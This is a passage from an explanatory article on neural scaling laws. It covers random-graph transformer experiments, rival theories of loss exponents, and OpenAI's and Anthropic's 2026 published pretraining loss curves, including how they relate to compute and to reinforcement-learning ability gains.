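The skill-frequency and language-statistics accounts both trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen link. Each node is a token, and the model has to predict the next token in the walk.

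The main graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links placed at random, so each node had about 13 neighbours on average. All the nodes were about equally common, and a walk was equally likely to move to any neighbour. The correlation between two steps of a walk fell exponentially with the number of steps between them. The data therefore had no power law in the token frequencies, the transitions or the correlations over distance.

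Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the experiment with more complex data. One version used walks on a graph linking each token to those that follow it in real web text, with links weighted by frequency. Others used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers. The loss still followed power laws in both N and D. As in their work on web text, they compared each fit with the best exponential curve. The last two columns give the exponential's mean squared error as a multiple of the power law's, calculated from their averages.

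| Training data | b for N | b for D | Exponential's error, varying N | Exponential's error, varying D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 times | 58 times |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 times | 24 times |
| Pairs of tokens from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 times | 390 times |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22 times | 60 times |
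| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11 times | 24 times |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15 times | 15 times |

The power law fit best in every comparison. When D varied, its advantage was at least as large on the larger random graph as on web text. Results were similar for a graph with a few highly connected nodes, which does have power laws in its structure, though the fit for N was somewhat worse. As the data became more like real language, the exponent for N fell by about half, while the exponent for D changed less.

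A better fit than an exponential is weak evidence for a power law, however, because an exponential levels off very quickly and almost any curve with a long, slow decline would also fit better. The comparison did not include other alternatives, such as a curve with a gradual bend. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents depended on which range of scales they included, and that the random-graph results required careful tuning.

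Simple statistics explain part of the result. If a program learned the graph by counting moves between nodes, the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss would shrink as 1/D, which is already a power law. This does not explain why the transformers' exponent is lower, at about 0.75. Hutter's explanation for exponents below 1 requires an endless supply of ever rarer items, but this graph has only about 107,000 possible moves, all roughly equally common. The nodes also do not form an obvious smooth surface. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training, or that larger networks might be easier to optimise, but they have not tested either idea.

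The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. It does not show whether power laws in the data cause the exponents seen in language, which are lower than those for random graphs in these experiments.

### Predicting the exponent and the break

Only the language-statistics theory has come close to predicting a language model's exponent in advance. Researchers can measure β before training anything, but measuring γ required models trained on the largest available datasets. Smaller models might be enough to measure γ, since the loss at short context lengths settles early, and using them to predict the exponent would test the theory more strictly.

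The dimension theory requires only one small trained network, because the measured dimension changed by only about 10% between the smallest and largest networks tested. But for language it gives only the loose lower limit on the exponent. The skill-frequency theory predicted exponents for artificial tasks whose frequencies the researchers had chosen. Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text from which to count frequencies beforehand, so for language the theory can explain an exponent only after someone has measured it. The random-graph experiments provide no formula for the exponent.

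The accounts also disagree about where an extrapolation should fail. In the dimension theory, the trend continues over a wide range of model sizes because resolution improves slowly. With d = 53, a thousand times as many parameters shrinks the side of each piece by only 12%. The trend ends when the data run out or the loss nears its floor. Sharma and Kaplan say the data might also vary slightly in further directions that only very large models can resolve. If so, the exponent would fall, and a forecast from small runs would be too optimistic.

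The skill-frequency theory gives less reason for confidence in extrapolating from small runs. Hutter showed that after D examples, most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency of about 1/D. The results of small runs therefore depend on common skills and contain almost no information about the frequencies of rare ones. If those frequencies depart from the power law, the loss curve will bend at larger scales, and small runs will not show this in advance. If the list of skills ends, the error will fall faster than forecast. The smooth average is also little help in predicting when a model will acquire any particular skill.

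According to the language-statistics theory, the curve should change slope when n* reaches the distance at which the decay of correlations changes, and flatten when n* reaches the model's context length. In the experiments, n* reached only a few tens of tokens. With the measured β for WikiText-103, a thousand times as much data would extend n* about 40-fold, well past the 32 tokens at which the decay changes, so the exponent of 0.141 should not hold that far. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. An architecture that learned this more slowly would have a lower exponent on the same text.

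Another risk is that the exponent partly reflects the training method, as Barkeshli and colleagues' results suggest. Their two-layer transformers trained on web text had an exponent for N of 0.50 with one scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates and 0.35 with another, though batch size and context length also differed. They note that the power law in N might even disappear if every model were perfectly tuned, because small models often fall short from poor training rather than lack of capacity. If the exponent does depend on the training method, a forecast could fail after a change of optimizer even when the large model is trained on the same text.

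## OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves, 2022 to 2026

A forecast from small training runs holds only if the large run uses the same architecture, data and training method. Commercial developers change these from one model to the next and rarely publish the resulting losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives loss figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic replied two weeks later with a curve of its own.

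The figures are for base models. These models have finished pretraining, where they learn to predict text, but have not yet had reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks and are rewarded for good results.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), is another name for cross-entropy loss.

The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out from training. The main values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. The last two columns are calculated from the loss.

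| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| A 2026 model that made breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two joined straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

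The range is wide partly because the first line averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss in that period. The steep decline began with GPT-5.3. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

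Part of the flat stretch may come from measuring loss per token. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, the loss of an equally good model would have risen from 0.91 to 0.956, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement. The tokenizer effect could not explain the decline in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

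The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out code. But every model predicts the same text, so an unusual sample would tend to raise or lower all the losses together. The small sample is a stronger reason to doubt that the trend holds for other text than to doubt that the later models predict this code better.

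### Why a curve against date is not a scaling law

A scaling law relates loss to a measured resource, such as compute. OpenAI's graph plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Two models released a year apart may differ in compute, C, but a new training recipe can also change the law's constants, a and b, and its fitted loss floor.

An example shows how a better recipe can look like extra compute. Suppose an old recipe follows

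loss = 0.4 C^(-0.18) + 0.5,

where C is a multiple of some earlier model's compute. The exponent is roughly the one from Epoch AI's re-fit of the Chinchilla formula, and the other constants are invented. A better recipe needs only 1/m of the compute to reach any given loss, so it follows the same curve with mC, the effective compute, in place of C.

| Recipe | m | C | Effective compute, mC | Loss |
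|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Old | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.764 |
| Better | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.764 |
| Much better | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.764 |

Loss alone does not distinguish the last three models. Multiplying C by m in the formula has the same effect as dividing a by m^b, so m = 10 lowers the coefficient a from 0.40 to 0.26 and moves the curve down.

Even the effective compute can't be calculated without knowing the floor, which is the entropy of the test text. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this entropy, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*. If the exponent stays at 0.18, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 2.6 times the effective compute with no floor, 11 times with a floor of 0.5 and 33 times with a floor of 0.6.

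The multiplier m can also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. If m grows as a power of C between those points, an exponent of 0.18 becomes 0.20. The better recipe then makes the curve steeper as well as lower, as transformers did relative to LSTMs.

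Estimates of how fast training recipes improve vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and two others that put the gain at three to four times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data was worth 12.0 times the compute and better model design 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This pace may be slower partly because some improvements bring little benefit in small models.

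Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores, since loss on a fixed text is not a fair measure when the training data differ. OpenAI's curve has this weakness, because adding more code to the training data will probably lower a model's loss on code even if the model improves little at anything else.

### What could have caused the faster decline

The flat years are as puzzling as the steep one. If better recipes alone doubled effective compute every eight months, it would grow 16-fold in 32 months, roughly the time from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. On the invented curve, that growth would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.75. The actual change was much smaller, possibly because OpenAI used its better recipes to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

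gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation for what followed. *gw's Shortform* argues that two years of research reached OpenAI's models all at once, just as the company resumed scaling up its pretraining runs after failing to do so for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud in similar terms around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have left enough time for another large run. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim that it is established.

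If gw is right, the decline since February is partly a catch-up and should slow. The average decline over the whole period, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 about four years later, is roughly 0.06 a year. That may be a better guide to the long-term pace than either of METR's two slopes.

But AI may also have sped up the research. 杨 reports Pachocki as saying that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, in which case the faster pace could last. Knowing the compute used for each model would help separate these explanations. If the recent models' losses fell on one curve when plotted against compute, larger runs would explain most of the decline. Small runs using each recipe at the same compute would directly measure how much the recipes improved.

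### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's pretraining losses. Techkoll reports that METR found these also seem to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's figures. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

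The heights of the two curves cannot be compared because each company tests its models on its own code. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared. Even that comparison is rough, since the same improvement in training can lower the loss by different amounts on different code. Whether and when each curve bends is more informative.

Anthropic's curve, like OpenAI's, plots loss against time rather than compute. If the training recipe has improved, inferring a model's compute from its loss with an older recipe's scaling law will give an overestimate. For the "much better" recipe in the invented example, the estimate would be ten times too high.

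### Gains from reinforcement learning

Kaplan compares the losses with an ability index that combines many benchmark results. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the similar index from Epoch AI. oaoage gives these values for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
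| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

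The companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect these gains. Letting the model reason first would not lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news, which cites Pachocki's post. The earlier finding that models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar ability therefore applies only to pretraining. Reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

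Loss and ability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. These models improved about two to three times as fast as others, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

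In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 change was specific to OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. He suggests that this is because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later.

When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching break in trend. METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models may differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long answer, and benchmark scores depend on both. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mainly from longer reasoning and its recent ones from better prediction, an index of those scores could rise steadily throughout.

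Pachocki proposed that developers set shared limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers can shift it by changing the training setup or test format. He added that a limit might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

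### Forecasts within one recipe and across recipes

Kaplan still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 depended on small models that shared its training methods. If a developer changes the training recipe, it has to train new small models and fit the law again. It needs to test more than one small size if the benefit of the change depends on scale. In Davidson's example, a test at 10^20 operations would show a gain of 10% in compute and miss most of the benefit at 10^25.

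Extrapolating OpenAI's curve against date is much riskier. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at METR's later rate, or in nearly three years at the earlier rate. On the invented curve, the same drop in loss takes 4.3 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.5 and 14 times with a floor of 0.6. Any predicted date for reaching 0.70 is therefore mostly a guess about OpenAI's future spending and research.

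Forecasts of ability from one training recipe to another can fail even when the loss is known exactly. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rises 10 points on the index for each 0.028 fall in loss. At o3's loss of 0.902, the line predicts a score of about 128, which is 21 points below o3's actual score.
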